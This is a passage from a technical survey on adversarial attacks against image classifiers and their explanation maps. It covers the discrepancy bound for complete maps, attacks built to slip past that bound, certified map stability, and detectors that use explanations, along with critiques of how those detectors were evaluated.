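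The table gives the guaranteed minimum for each version, where $m$ is the margin. The example uses a margin of 5, ten classes and 196 map entries.

| Version | Guaranteed minimum | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| One class, ℓ1 or ℓ2 | 0 | 0 |
| Two classes, ℓ1 | $m/2$ | 2.5 |
| All classes, ℓ1 | $m/C$ | 0.5 |
| Two classes, ℓ2 | $m/(2\sqrt d)$ | 0.18 |
| All classes, ℓ2 | $m/(C\sqrt d)$ | 0.036 |

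How well a version separates attacked images from harmlessly changed ones depends on how far each kind of change moves its maps. The theorem gives a minimum only for attacks, so a higher minimum does not by itself make a version better at detecting them. If the movement from harmless changes is spread evenly over the entries, the ℓ2 norm shrinks it by the same factor as the movement from an attack.

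### Which maps satisfy the bound

Boopathy and colleagues also prove a more general bound for maps whose entries add up to $g(f_c(x))$, where $g$ is an increasing function and is the same for every class:

$$D_2(x,x') \ge \tfrac12\big[g(f_y(x))-g(f_{y'}(x))\big]$$

The proof is the same, since an increasing function preserves the order of the logits and so keeps the attacker's lead non-negative. The simplest case is a change of scale. If someone computes a CAM on a 14 by 14 grid without dividing by the number of cells, every map adds up to 196 times its logit. The bound is then 98 times the margin, but the discrepancy grows by the same factor as the bound, so the defender gains nothing. The argument also works for maps that add up to class probabilities, where the bound is half the difference between the clean probabilities and therefore at most 0.5.

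The proof requires less than exact completeness. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that an explanation method without a baseline cannot always satisfy completeness and also give a score of zero to inputs that have no effect. For example, if a function always outputs 3, no input has any effect, so every score must be zero, but completeness requires the scores to add up to 3. IG avoids this contradiction by using a baseline.

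The bound still holds for IG with any baseline. The proof uses only the change in a map's sum between the clean and the perturbed image, and the baseline's logit cancels in that change. A constant bias in the last layer of a CAM network cancels too. The bound requires the sum of a class's map to change by as much as the class's logit.

Clipping negative entries, as Grad-CAM does, breaks this condition. Suppose the target's map has two entries, 6.1 and −5.1, which add up to a logit of 1, and the original class has a logit of 6. The attacker changes the −5.1 to 0 and leaves the original class's map unchanged. The target's logit rises to 6.1, so the prediction changes. But the target's clipped map is (6.1, 0) both before and after the attack, so the discrepancy between the clipped maps is zero.

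Rescaling each map separately for display can have the same effect. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives two common ways to rescale a CAM to the range from 0 to 1. One replaces negative entries with zero and divides by the largest entry. The other subtracts the smallest entry and divides by the difference between the largest and the smallest. Suppose the target's map is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0), with a logit of 1, and an attack multiplies every entry by 6.1. Either method produces the same displayed map, (1, 0.6, 0.4, 0), before and after the attack.

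Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024) describe this problem for maps of diseased and damaged grain in *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*. When software scales each map by its own maximum, the strongest pixels in all the maps get the same shade, although their values may differ drastically. They recommend dividing all the maps in a set by one shared value. If that value is $s$, the bound still holds and becomes the margin divided by $2s$.

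Subramanya and colleagues clipped the Grad-CAM maps in the hidden-patch experiments and scaled them to sum to 1 regardless of the logit, so the bound does not apply to them. A joint attack that succeeds on such maps does not contradict the theorem.

### How tight the bound is

Boopathy and colleagues computed the discrepancy and its bound on test images for two small convolutional networks to see how close real discrepancies come to the bound. They sorted the values of each quantity separately and reported them at every tenth percentile. The table shows three of these percentiles.

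| Percentile | MNIST, discrepancy | MNIST, "classification margin" | CIFAR-10, discrepancy | CIFAR-10, "classification margin" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 5.91 | 5.23 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| 50th (median) | 9.82 | 8.11 | 4.36 | 3.54 |
| 90th | 18.58 | 16.60 | 10.43 | 8.43 |

They conclude that the bound is quite tight, because the gap between the two quantities is small compared with the variation from image to image. However, the label "classification margin" is ambiguous, because they describe this quantity as the right-hand side of the bound, which is half the margin. If the figures are half-margins, the median discrepancy is 21% above the bound on MNIST and 23% above it on CIFAR-10. If they are full margins, the median bounds are 4.06 and 1.77, and the median discrepancies are about 2.4 and 2.5 times the bounds.

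The percentiles of the discrepancy and the margin also come from separate rankings, so the image with the median discrepancy may not be the one with the median margin. Similar distributions therefore do not show that each image's discrepancy is close to its own bound.

### Small margins and the scale of the logits

The bound is weakest for images that the classifier is least sure about. With a margin of 0.1, it requires a discrepancy of only 0.05, which a harmless change to the image could easily produce. On CIFAR-10, the bound was at most 0.52 for a tenth of the test images under either reading of the label. An attacker who will accept any wrong answer can also pick the class with the second-highest logit. If the clean logits are 6, 5.5 and 1, switching to the second class requires a discrepancy of at least 0.25, while switching to the third requires at least 2.5.

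The size of the bound also depends on the scale of the logits, which has no effect on the predicted class. If the last layer has no bias, multiplying all its weights by 10 multiplies every logit by 10. The network still makes the same prediction for every image, clean or perturbed, so the same perturbations fool it. But the margin, the CAMs, the discrepancy and the bound all become ten times as large. A discrepancy of 9.82 on one network and 4.36 on another therefore does not mean that attacks on the first are easier to detect, and a detection threshold chosen for one network may not work for another.

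The bound also doesn't depend on where the evidence in a map lies. It holds even for maps that have the whole logit in the top left corner, where the two-class discrepancy is just the average absolute change in the two logits. A defender with the clean and perturbed logits could therefore calculate the guaranteed part of the discrepancy without any explanation maps. Maps can add to it only through changes that cancel out in the logit, such as evidence that moves from one part of the image to another.

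## How far an attacker can lower the discrepancy

For maps that satisfy completeness, a successful attack has a two-class discrepancy of at least half the margin. The theorem does not show how close a real attack can come to that minimum. Boopathy and colleagues investigated this by searching for perturbations that change the prediction with as little discrepancy as possible, which they call interpretability sneaking attacks. These are joint attacks, but unlike ADV², they are designed to keep each class's map close to the clean map of the same class.

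### The attack objective

The attacker chooses a target class $y'$ and solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ \lambda\max\Big\{\max_{j\ne y'} f_j(x+\delta)-f_{y'}(x+\delta),\,-\tau\Big\} + D_2(x,x+\delta) \qquad \text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

The inner maximum selects the highest-scoring class other than the target. The first term falls as the target's score rises relative to that class's score, and stops falling once the target leads by $\tau$, which Boopathy and colleagues set to 0.1. This limit keeps the discrepancy down, because a larger lead would raise its minimum. A lead of 0.1 over the original class adds only 0.05 to that minimum.

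The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the attacker values changing the prediction relative to keeping the discrepancy small. If $\lambda$ is too low, the attacker does best to leave the image unchanged. For a margin of 5, the unchanged image gives an objective of $5\lambda$ and a successful attack gives at least $2.55 - 0.1\lambda$, so the attack can be the better choice only if $\lambda$ is at least 0.5. The same threshold applies to any margin if the maps satisfy completeness.

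Boopathy and colleagues used bisection to look for the lowest weight at which the attack succeeds. If the attack succeeds at a weight of 1 and fails at 0, the program tries 0.5. It then tries a lower weight after each success and a higher one after each failure, halving the interval each time. At each weight, PGD searches for the perturbation. Of the successful attacks, the one with the lowest weight puts the most emphasis on a small discrepancy.

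All these attacks had a fixed target class, so an attacker who is free to choose the class might reach a lower discrepancy.

Boopathy and colleagues first ran the search on the photograph of a monkey that PGD had turned into a "fish". With the ℓ1 two-class measure, the discrepancy stayed high and nearly flat as the perturbation budget grew, even though a larger budget gives the attacker more freedom. When the search minimised only the discrepancy for "monkey", it kept the "monkey" map similar to its clean version, but the "fish" map correlated even less with its own clean version than under ordinary PGD.

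### Scores and slopes

They then repeated the search on test images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet with broad classes such as "monkey" and "fish". To compare different kinds of map, they divided each class's difference by the range of its clean map:

$$D_{\text{norm}} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{c\in S}\left\|\frac{I(x,c)-I(x',c)}{\max_j [I(x,c)]_j-\min_j [I(x,c)]_j}\right\|_p$$

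For example, a clean map with entries 4, 2, 1 and −2 has a range of 6, so an ℓ1 distance of 15 becomes a score of 2.5. Multiplying all the logits and maps by 10 no longer changes the score. The normalisation also divides the clean and perturbed maps by the same number, which avoids the problem with maps that software rescales for display. If $R$ is the larger of the two clean ranges, the two-class ℓ1 score of a successful attack is at least the margin divided by $2R$.

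A second quantity, the normalised slope, describes how the score responds to a larger budget. For each image, Boopathy and colleagues found the smallest budget $\varepsilon^*$ at which PGD could change the prediction, then compared the scores at $\varepsilon^*$ and $1.6\,\varepsilon^*$:

$$\text{slope} = \frac{\big|D_{\text{norm}}(1.6\,\varepsilon^*)-D_{\text{norm}}(\varepsilon^*)\big|\,/\,D_{\text{norm}}(\varepsilon^*)}{0.6}$$

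Each cell of the table gives the average score, then the slope. The one-class columns refer to the original class. A slope of 0.05 means that a budget 60% larger changed the score by 3%. A high score with a low slope indicates that the attacker could not easily lower the measure.

| Dataset | Map | Norm | One class | Two classes | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CAM | ℓ1 | 1.95 / 0.145 | 2.50 / 0.050 | 1.79 / 0.077 |
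| CIFAR-10 | CAM | ℓ2 | 0.13 / 0.237 | 0.36 / 0.067 | 0.27 / 0.081 |
| CIFAR-10 | IG | ℓ1 | 4.95 / 0.019 | 4.98 / 0.018 | 2.85 / 0.136 |
| CIFAR-10 | IG | ℓ2 | 0.12 / 0.011 | 0.13 / 0.009 | 0.09 / 0.024 |
| MNIST | CAM | ℓ1 | 3.07 / 0.081 | 3.27 / 0.022 | 2.53 / 0.041 |
| Restricted ImageNet | CAM | ℓ1 | 49.3 / 0.101 | 62.0 / 0.033 | 49.9 / 0.056 |

The two-class measure had the highest score and the lowest slope in every row, and also for Grad-CAM++ and the other combinations of map, norm and dataset that Boopathy and colleagues tested. For CAM on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ1 norm, the larger budget changed the two-class score by about 3% and the one-class score by about 9%. For IG on the same dataset, including the second class made almost no difference.

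The two norms have to be compared by their slopes rather than their scores, because the ℓ1 norm of any list of numbers is at least as large as its ℓ2 norm. In every comparison, the ℓ1 slope was lower than the ℓ2 slope for CAM and Grad-CAM++ but higher for IG. The ℓ1 norm has the stronger guarantee for all complete maps, but the search results favor it only for the CAM family.

Scores for maps of different sizes are not comparable either, because the ℓ1 score adds up all the entries of a map and so tends to be higher for larger maps. This probably explains much of the difference between Restricted ImageNet and the other datasets. It also weakens the case for IG, which Boopathy and colleagues rank as the most resistant map for its high score and low slope, because IG has an entry for every pixel. IG's two-class ℓ1 slope on MNIST was also no lower than CAM's. They could not complete the IG search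 on Restricted ImageNet within 200 hours.

The theorem allows a one-class discrepancy of zero, but for CAM on CIFAR-10 the lowest value the search found was 1.95. Because all classes share the same feature maps, it may be difficult in practice to raise one class's map without changing another's. A better search might also have come closer to zero.

The slopes cover a narrow range of budgets. At $1.6\,\varepsilon^*$ the attacker has little more than the minimum needed to change the prediction. In the ADV² experiments, ordinary PGD reached the target class with a probability close to 1, which suggests that the budget of 0.031 was well above the minimum. The low slopes do not rule out a larger fall in the discrepancy at such larger budgets.

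### Same-class and cross-class comparison

The success of ADV² seems to conflict with these results. Boopathy and colleagues' explanation is that earlier joint attacks kept the discrepancy small for only one class. But ADV² matches the target class's map to the original class's clean map, and the hidden-patch attack by Subramanya and colleagues doesn't use a clean map in its objective.

A perfect cross-class match does not make the two-class discrepancy small. If the target's map after the attack equals the original class's clean map, its distance from its own clean version is

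$$\|I(x',y')-I(x,y')\|_1 = \|I(x,y)-I(x,y')\|_1$$

The right side is the distance between two maps of the clean image, so no perturbation can reduce it. By completeness, this distance is at least the margin. By the triangle inequality, even if the match is imperfect, the target's map must move by at least this distance minus the remaining mismatch.

In the following example, the clean image has a logit of 6 for "cat" and 1 for "dog". One attack matches the displayed map exactly, and the other minimises the two-class discrepancy.

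| | Clean image | Perfect match | Least discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat map | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 2.9, 2, 1, 0 | 3, 2, 1, 0 |
| Dog map | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 3, 2, 0.1, 1 |
| Cat and dog logits | 6 and 1 | 5.9 and 6 | 6 and 6.1 |
| Displayed map's distance from the clean cat map | 0 | 0 | 1.9 |
| Cat map's distance from its clean version | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Dog map's distance from its clean version | 0 | 7 | 5.1 |
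| Two-class discrepancy | 0 | 3.55 | 2.55 |

Both attacks make the classifier predict "dog" with a lead of 0.1. One matches the displayed map perfectly, so a person who looks only at that map sees no change, but the dog map has moved by 7. The other lowers the two-class discrepancy to 2.55, the minimum for this margin and lead, but visibly changes the displayed map, by 1.9. In this example, hiding the attack from the viewer makes it easier to detect with the two-class measure.

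Zhang and colleagues reported map differences for ADV², but these do not show how far each class's map moved from its own clean version. For raw CAMs, the theorem guarantees that the two classes' distances added up to at least the margin.

### What a failed search proves

If an attack on an image succeeds with a discrepancy of 3.5, the minimum for that image is at most 3.5, but it could be lower. If the margin is 5, the theorem implies that the minimum is at least 2.5, so it lies between 2.5 and 3.5. A one-class measure has no such lower bound, so a better search could lower its score by any amount.

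An attack's success can depend heavily on how it searches, as the development of ADV² shows. Zhang and colleagues found that plain PGD was often ineffective on their objective. Against gradient saliency, PGD got almost no information about how to improve the map, because the gradient of a ReLU network is constant within each linear region. The attack worked once they replaced the gradient of ReLU with a smooth approximation. They also made the search much more efficient by running several hundred steps of an ordinary attack before starting to control the map.

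IG also relies on gradients, so a search against IG maps may have the same difficulty. If so, IG's low slopes could be due partly to a weak search rather than to a real obstacle for the attacker.

### Certified stability for CAM

A certificate is a proof that covers every perturbation up to a stated size. *Certified Interpretability Robustness for Class Activation Mapping* (Gu, Weng and colleagues, 2023) introduced CORGI, an algorithm that certifies which $k$ cells of a CAM are highest. For a given image, let $r^*$ be the size of the smallest perturbation that changes this set. Any attack that changes the set gives an upper bound on $r^*$, and CORGI gives a lower bound.

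CORGI starts with a trial budget and uses an existing method, CNN-Cert, to calculate a range for every value in the last convolutional layer. No perturbation within the budget can push a value outside its range. CORGI then combines these ranges with the weights of the final layer to get a range for each CAM cell. To calculate the lower end, it uses the lowest possible value where the weight is positive and the highest where the weight is negative. It does the opposite for the upper end.

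In the earlier cat-and-dog network, for example, the top left cell of the cat map is (2 × 8 − 1 × 0)/4 = 4. Suppose that within some budget the first feature value stays between 7.5 and 8.5 and the second between 0 and 0.5. The CAM cell then stays between (15 − 0.5)/4 = 3.625 and (17 − 0)/4 = 4.25. If no other cell can exceed 3.625, this cell must remain the highest. For general $k$, the condition is

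$$\min_{i\,\in\,\text{top }k} L_i \ \ge\ \max_{i\,\notin\,\text{top }k} U_i$$

where $L_i$ and $U_i$ are the lower and upper ends of the range for cell $i$. CORGI repeats the test with different budgets, using a binary search to find the largest one that passes.

Gu and colleagues tested CORGI on German traffic signs, using 48-by-48-pixel images and a network with four convolutional layers. For one "no entry" sign, CORGI certified that the 15 highest cells would stay the same under any perturbation of up to 0.0009. An attack with a budget of 0.002 displaced one of the 15 cells, and one with a budget of 0.07 displaced 12. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the certified budget is less than a quarter of 1/255, the smallest change an 8-bit image can store.

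They also compared attacks and certificates on 100 "no entry" and 100 "priority road" signs. The smallest successful attack was a median of 5.0 times the certified size for "no entry" and 4.7 times for "priority road", excluding nine images with a ratio of 20 or more. The true value of $r^*$ lies between the certified size and the smallest successful attack, but we cannot tell from the ratio alone whether the attack was weak or the certificate too cautious.

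Part of the difficulty is that the set of top $k$ cells must stay exactly the same. If the 15th and 16th cells have nearly equal values, a tiny perturbation can swap them without meaningfully changing the map. Gu and colleagues could certify larger perturbations where the gap between these values was larger. They also proved a weaker guarantee, which only requires the top $k$ cells to stay within a somewhat larger set of the highest cells. Relaxing the requirement slightly increased the certified size considerably, and further relaxation helped less and less.

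The theorem about the two-class discrepancy shows that maps must change when an attack succeeds, whereas CORGI guarantees that a map's highest cells cannot change under a small enough perturbation. CORGI's guarantee covers only the class that the classifier originally predicted and only the ranking of cells, which can stay the same when the prediction changes. Ruling out a changed prediction requires certifying the prediction separately and using the smaller of the two budgets. In the traffic-sign experiments, the map's budget was almost always the smaller one.

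The calculation took about a minute per image even on this small network, and the ranges from CNN-Cert become too wide to be useful on large ones. In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) certified maps for much larger ImageNet classifiers by sampling. They add random noise to the image 100 times, compute a map for each copy, and record whether each pixel is in the top K% of the map. If a pixel falls on the same side of this cutoff often enough, a statistical test certifies it with 99.9% confidence. Otherwise, the pixel gets no guarantee.

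The method works with any type of map, and Anani and colleagues applied it to twelve, including CAM and IG. The guarantee applies to the majority result over noisy copies of an image, not to the map of the single image. It covers perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of up to 0.10. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over the 150,528 colour values of a 224 by 224 image, changes each value by 0.00026, about a hundredth of the budgets in the ADV² experiments.

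The method could certify almost none of the IG map at the level of input pixels, because the ranking of its pixels changed too much under noise. This suggests that IG may also have scored high in the search by Boopathy and colleagues because its maps change a lot under any perturbation, whether or not it is an attack.

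## What a working detector needs

The two-class discrepancy compares maps of the clean image with maps of the perturbed image. At run time, a defender has only the image that arrived, which may or may not be an attack. The defender also doesn't know the true class. If the image was attacked, the predicted class is the attacker's target, and any other class could be the true one. *ExAD* (Vardhan, Liu and colleagues, 2021) raises this objection to detectors that rely on a change in an image's map. A defender who had the clean image could classify it and would not need a detector.

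The defender could guess that the class with the second-highest logit is the original one. This guess is plausible for an attack that stops as soon as the target class's logit is slightly above the others, but less so for a confident attack like ADV², which can leave the other classes in any order. None of the detectors described below compares the maps of the top two classes. Even with a correct guess, the defender would still not have the clean maps.

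Detectors therefore use a substitute for the clean image's map. The lower bound on the discrepancy holds for every attacker, but only for comparisons with the clean image, so experiments must show whether a detector that uses a substitute works. The important measures are the detection rate (the share of attacked images that the detector flags) and the false-alarm rate (the share of clean images that it flags).

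### A noisy copy of the same image

Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues (2024), in *PASA*, use a noisy copy of the incoming image as the reference. Their detector works in four steps:

1. Compute the image's logits and its IG map.
2. Add random noise to the image and compute both again.
3. Add up the absolute changes in the logits and, separately, in the map.
4. Compare the two totals with thresholds learned from clean images.

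The paper sets the threshold for each total to give a false-alarm rate of 1%, 5% or 10%. It gives two rules for combining the totals. Under the first, the detector flags an image if either total fails its test, and under the second, only if both fail. If each total has a 5% false-alarm rate, the first rule could flag up to 10% of clean images and the second at most 5%.

The main results are AUC scores, which summarise performance over all thresholds. An AUC is the probability that the detector rates a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. In the table, BIM is an attack similar to PGD but without the random starting point, and C&W is an attack by Carlini and Wagner that searches for a very small perturbation.

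| Attack and budget | MNIST | CIFAR-10, VGG network | CIFAR-10, ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 8/255 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| PGD, 64/255 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| BIM, 8/255 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| BIM, 64/255 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| C&W, 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Average of 14 attack settings | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.93 |

On MNIST, the detector separates PGD images from clean ones almost perfectly but does little better than guessing on BIM images, although the two attacks are very similar.

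The direction of the test also depends on the dataset. Noise changed the logits and maps of attacked images more than those of clean images on MNIST, but less on CIFAR-10, where a small discrepancy therefore indicates an attack. Bhusal and colleagues think that clean CIFAR-10 images lie close to the boundaries between classes, where noise has a large effect, and that attacked images lie further away. A defender has to know which pattern applies. Bhusal and colleagues also chose the amount of noise by testing it on attacked images, so the detector depends partly on the attacks it faces.

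A map may add little to this kind of test. For a single-layer network, Bhusal and colleagues derive that the change in the IG map is roughly proportional to the change in the output. They also describe an earlier detector, by Roth and colleagues, that comes closer to a two-class comparison without using maps. It measures how noise changes the difference in logits between pairs of classes. That detector needs more than 2,000 noisy copies of each image, and Hosseini and colleagues later built images that evade it.

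*Detection Defense Against Adversarial Attacks with Saliency Map* (2020) alters the image with its own saliency map instead of noise. At one setting, this detected 68.4% of images from FGSM, a one-step attack, and 76.8% of those from the C&W attack. Giving the map more weight raised the detection rate but also changed the predictions for more clean images.

### Typical explanations for each class

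A detector could also compare an input's explanation with a record of what explanations for the predicted class normally look like. In *Extending XReason*, Jemaa, Rashid and Tahar (2025) built such a detector for network traffic, where a classifier made of decision trees labels traffic as normal or as an attack on the network. XReason uses logical reasoning to find a minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction, and this set serves as the explanation instead of a map.

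To prepare the detector, Jemaa and colleagues explain every training record and list the important features for each predicted class. For each of these features, they store an interval of typical values. For a new record, the detector predicts the class, finds the important features, and counts those that are not on the class's list or have a value outside the stored interval. The score is this count divided by the number of important features. If two of a record's five important features fail the check, its score is 0.4.

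The detector identified 1,731 of 2,821 adversarial records, or 61%. Jemaa and colleagues report no false-alarm rate, so the result does not show whether the detector can tell attacks from ordinary traffic. They also did not test an attacker who keeps the important values inside the stored intervals.

Intervals suit traffic records because a feature such as packet length means the same thing in every record. But a pixel in the top left corner may show a cat in one photograph and the sky in the next, so a typical score for that pixel is of little use.

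*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) also compares inputs with trusted examples, but uses "attribution" in another sense. It measures whether the network's losses on two inputs rise and fall together when the network's parameters change, and it doesn't use explanation maps.

### Learned detectors

For images, researchers have trained networks to recognise abnormal explanations. *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations with Saliency* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2018) trained one classifier on images together with their saliency maps. *Unsupervised Detection of Adversarial Examples with Model Explanations* (2021) instead trains one network per class to reconstruct normal explanations, on the assumption that it will reconstruct unusual ones badly.

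ExAD, the detector by Vardhan and colleagues, uses five explainers, including IG, and has a separate network for each combination of class and explainer, so ten classes require 50 networks. After the classifier predicts a class, each explainer produces a map for that class, and the matching network labels the map as normal or abnormal. ExAD flags the image if any map is abnormal.

Vardhan and colleagues built two versions of the detector. The first is trained on the maps of both normal and attacked images. The second is trained to reconstruct only normal maps, and it flags a map as abnormal if the reconstruction error is large. They tested both on six attacks that were not designed to evade the detector.

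| Dataset | Detection, first version | False alarms | Detection, second version | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 0.90% | 100% | 0.62% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 100% | 1.08% | 100% | 0.85% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98–100% | 0.95% | 99–100% | 0.82% |

These are the best rates among the detectors discussed here, but the test was narrow. It used only 100 images per attack and dataset, so even a perfect score is compatible with a true detection rate of about 97%. Two of the attacks used a perturbation budget of 0.3 on CIFAR-10, almost ten times the budget in the ADV² experiments.

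The target was also always the next class in the list, so every attacked image labelled class 5 came from class 4. The first version could have learned to recognise traces of that one source class. Vardhan and colleagues concluded that abnormal maps seemed to depend more on the original class and the general type of attack than on the specific attack. The second version could not learn these traces from its training data, but the attacks in its test also always targeted the next class.

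### The spread of scores within one map

*ML-LOO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) needs no reference map. It uses the spread of scores within a single map, which tends to be wider for attacked images. To make the map, the method masks one pixel value at a time and records how far the probability of the predicted class falls. It measures the spread by the interquartile range, the difference between the 75th and 25th percentiles of the scores, so a map with a few very high scores and the rest near zero has a small range.

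This measure alone did not work well on attacks that make the classifier confident in the wrong class. Yang and colleagues therefore also computed the spread for neurons in the middle layers and trained a logistic regression to combine the results. They trained it on 1,000 clean images and 1,000 images altered by the same attack they then tested it on. The table gives the detection rates for C&W.

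| Dataset and network | At 1% false alarms | At 5% false alarms | At 10% false alarms | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 86% | 98% | 99% | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 33% | 84% | 98% | 0.977 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 33% | 70% | 92% | 0.967 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 7% | 66% | 88% | 0.958 |

All four AUC scores are above 0.95, but in the last row the detector misses 93% of attacks when it is allowed to flag only 1% of clean images. A detector can have a high AUC and still perform poorly at the low false-alarm rates a defender needs.

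Much of the detector's success seems to depend on training with known attacks and on the choice of explainer. Bhusal and colleagues tested a simpler version that used only the spread of an IG map, with a threshold learned from clean images. Its average AUC on CIFAR-10 was 0.51 for one network and 0.61 for the other.

### Disagreement among explainers

ADV² images built to fool one explainer rarely fool another, and a detector might exploit this. Zhang and colleagues measured how far each attack on ResNet-50 moved each explainer's map from its map of the clean image. The table gives the average difference per pixel, with explainers in rows and attacks in columns.

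| Explainer | Attack on gradient saliency | Attack on CAM | Attack on MASK | Attack on RTS | Prediction only (PGD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| CAM | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| MASK | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| RTS | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.22 |

The difference is at most 0.09 for the explainer under attack and at least 0.09 for every other explainer. But these figures again depend on the clean image. A defender can only compare the explainers' maps of the incoming image with one another, and explainers also disagree about ordinary images. Zhang and colleagues name this disagreement as an obstacle to combining explainers. They did not build a detector, so the table gives no detection rates.

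*Interpretability is a Kind of Safety* (2023) presents X-Ensemble, a detector that learns from examples how to combine explainers. It trains a separate network on the maps from each of four explainers and a fifth network on the images. A random forest (a collection of decision trees) then combines the networks' outputs. The paper argues that a random forest is hard to attack directly because it has no gradient for an attacker to follow. But the networks that feed it do have gradients, and some attacks need only the final decision.

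### Attacks Meet Interpretability

A detector's first evaluation can be misleading, as the history of AmI ("Attacks Meet Interpretability") shows. Tao and colleagues presented this detector for face recognition in 2018 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. AmI looks for neurons that respond to features people can recognise, such as eyes, noses and mouths. It then copies the network, strengthening these neurons and weakening the others. If the two networks identify a face differently, AmI flags the image. Tao and colleagues reported detection rates of 85% to 98% for several attacks.

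Carlini (2019), in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, found that AmI gave no protection against an attacker who could choose any wrong identity. The attack used no knowledge of AmI. Carlini sought a confident wrong answer from the original network alone, and tried new target identities until both networks made the same mistake. This eventually worked for every image, so AmI detected 0% of the attacks while flagging 9.9% of clean images.

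Ma and Ye (2025) retested AmI in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*. With its default settings, AmI detected only 19% to 66% of attacked images. They could match the published rates only by adjusting, for each attack, how much AmI strengthens the chosen neurons. A defender who doesn't know which attack is coming cannot do that. The results also varied with the operating system and the software library.

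At one setting, AmI flagged all 1,320 images in a C&W test that had fooled the original network, but it also flagged 4,948 (92%) of the 5,385 images that the original network still classified correctly. The result therefore doesn't answer Carlini. Ma and Ye point out that the original evaluation used only adversarial images, so it could not have revealed this problem.

### Attackers who know the detector

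An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defence. AmI failed even against an attack that was not adaptive, and Carlini expected an adaptive one to be more efficient. Adaptation had already helped ADV², which evaded most of the feature-squeezing tests with an extra term in its objective.

Vardhan and colleagues tested the first version of ExAD against an adaptive attack. They took an image that already fooled the classifier and altered it further so that one explainer's map resembled the map of a normal image from the target class. This hides the attack better than copying the clean image's own map would, because a map that looks normal for a cat may look abnormal for a dog.

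The attack usually fooled the network for the explainer it targeted. For example, when it targeted an explainer that multiplies the gradient by the input, that explainer's network flagged only 19% of the images. With the other explainers' networks included, ExAD detected between 88.6% and 99.7%, depending on which explainer was targeted. Explainers of a similar type tended to fail together, so five similar explainers would give less protection than five of different types.

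Attempts to control all five maps at once failed, partly because the explainers needed different search settings and the program often ran out of memory. The attack also had to imitate the map of one particular image. An attacker could more easily target the detector's output directly, since any map the detector accepts would do. The 88.6% is therefore an upper limit on ExAD's worst-case detection rate in these experiments.

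Bhusal and colleagues also tested their detector, PASA, against an attacker who knows how it works. They report that attacking the prediction and the map together took more computation and that PASA remained competitive. By contrast, Yang and colleagues used standard attacks in their main experiments, and Jemaa and colleagues used only their own attack on the classifier.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

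Even a detector that withstands adaptive attacks may produce too many false alarms to be useful. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is an attack, and a detector flags 95% of attacks and 5% of clean inputs. Out of 100,000 inputs, it flags 95 of the 100 attacks and 4,995 of the 99,900 clean inputs. Only 95 of its 5,090 alarms, or about 2%, are real.

In general, if a share $q$ of inputs are attacks, the detection rate is $d$ and the false-alarm rate is $a$, the share of alarms that are real is

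$$\frac{qd}{qd+(1-q)a}$$

The next table applies this formula to some of the published rates, again with 1 attack per 1,000 inputs.

| Detector and test | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 ResNet, C&W | 98% | 5% | 1.9% |
| The same, with a stricter threshold | 86% | 1% | 7.9% |
| Yang and colleagues, CIFAR-100 DenseNet, C&W | 7% | 1% | 0.7% |
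| Vardhan and colleagues, second version, CIFAR-10 | almost 100% | 0.82% | 10.9% |

Lowering the false-alarm rate helps much more than catching the last few attacks. At a detection rate of 95%, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.095%, or roughly 1 clean image in 1,000, for half of the alarms to be real. Yang and colleagues used only 1,000 clean images for each attack, which is too few to measure a rate that low.

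The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on how common attacks are. If 1 input in 10 is an attack, 68% of the alarms from the detector in the first example are real. An attacker can also cause false alarms on purpose. Vardhan and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation-only attack could make ExAD flag images that the classifier gets right.

A detection rate of 95% also protects less than it seems to if the classifier lets an attacker keep trying. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one gets through exceeds 50% by the fourteenth attempt. If a person reviews the alarms by looking at the displayed map, a joint attack can make real alarms look like the many false ones.

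## Turning the discrepancy into a training loss

A training program has the clean image and its true class, which a detector lacks. It can perturb the image and measure how far each class's map moves, but the target class a future attacker will choose is still unknown. Boopathy and colleagues therefore changed the two-class discrepancy so that it needs no target, and trained networks to keep the new measure small.

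### Replacing the target class

The target-free discrepancy keeps the term for the true class $y$ and replaces the target's term with a weighted sum over all the other classes:

$$\tilde D(x,x') = \tfrac12\|I(x,y)-I(x',y)\|_1 + \tfrac12\sum_{c\ne y} p_c(x')\,\|I(x,c)-I(x',c)\|_1$$

The weight $p_c(x')$ is the softmax probability of class $c$ on the perturbed image. If the perturbation fools the classifier, the class it now predicts has the largest weight. The published formula uses $t$ for the excluded class, although the rest of the paper mostly uses $y$ for the true class. An IBM patent by several of the same people, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), *Interpretability-Aware Adversarial Attack and Defense Method for Deep Learnings*, gives the same formula and defines $t$ as the true label.

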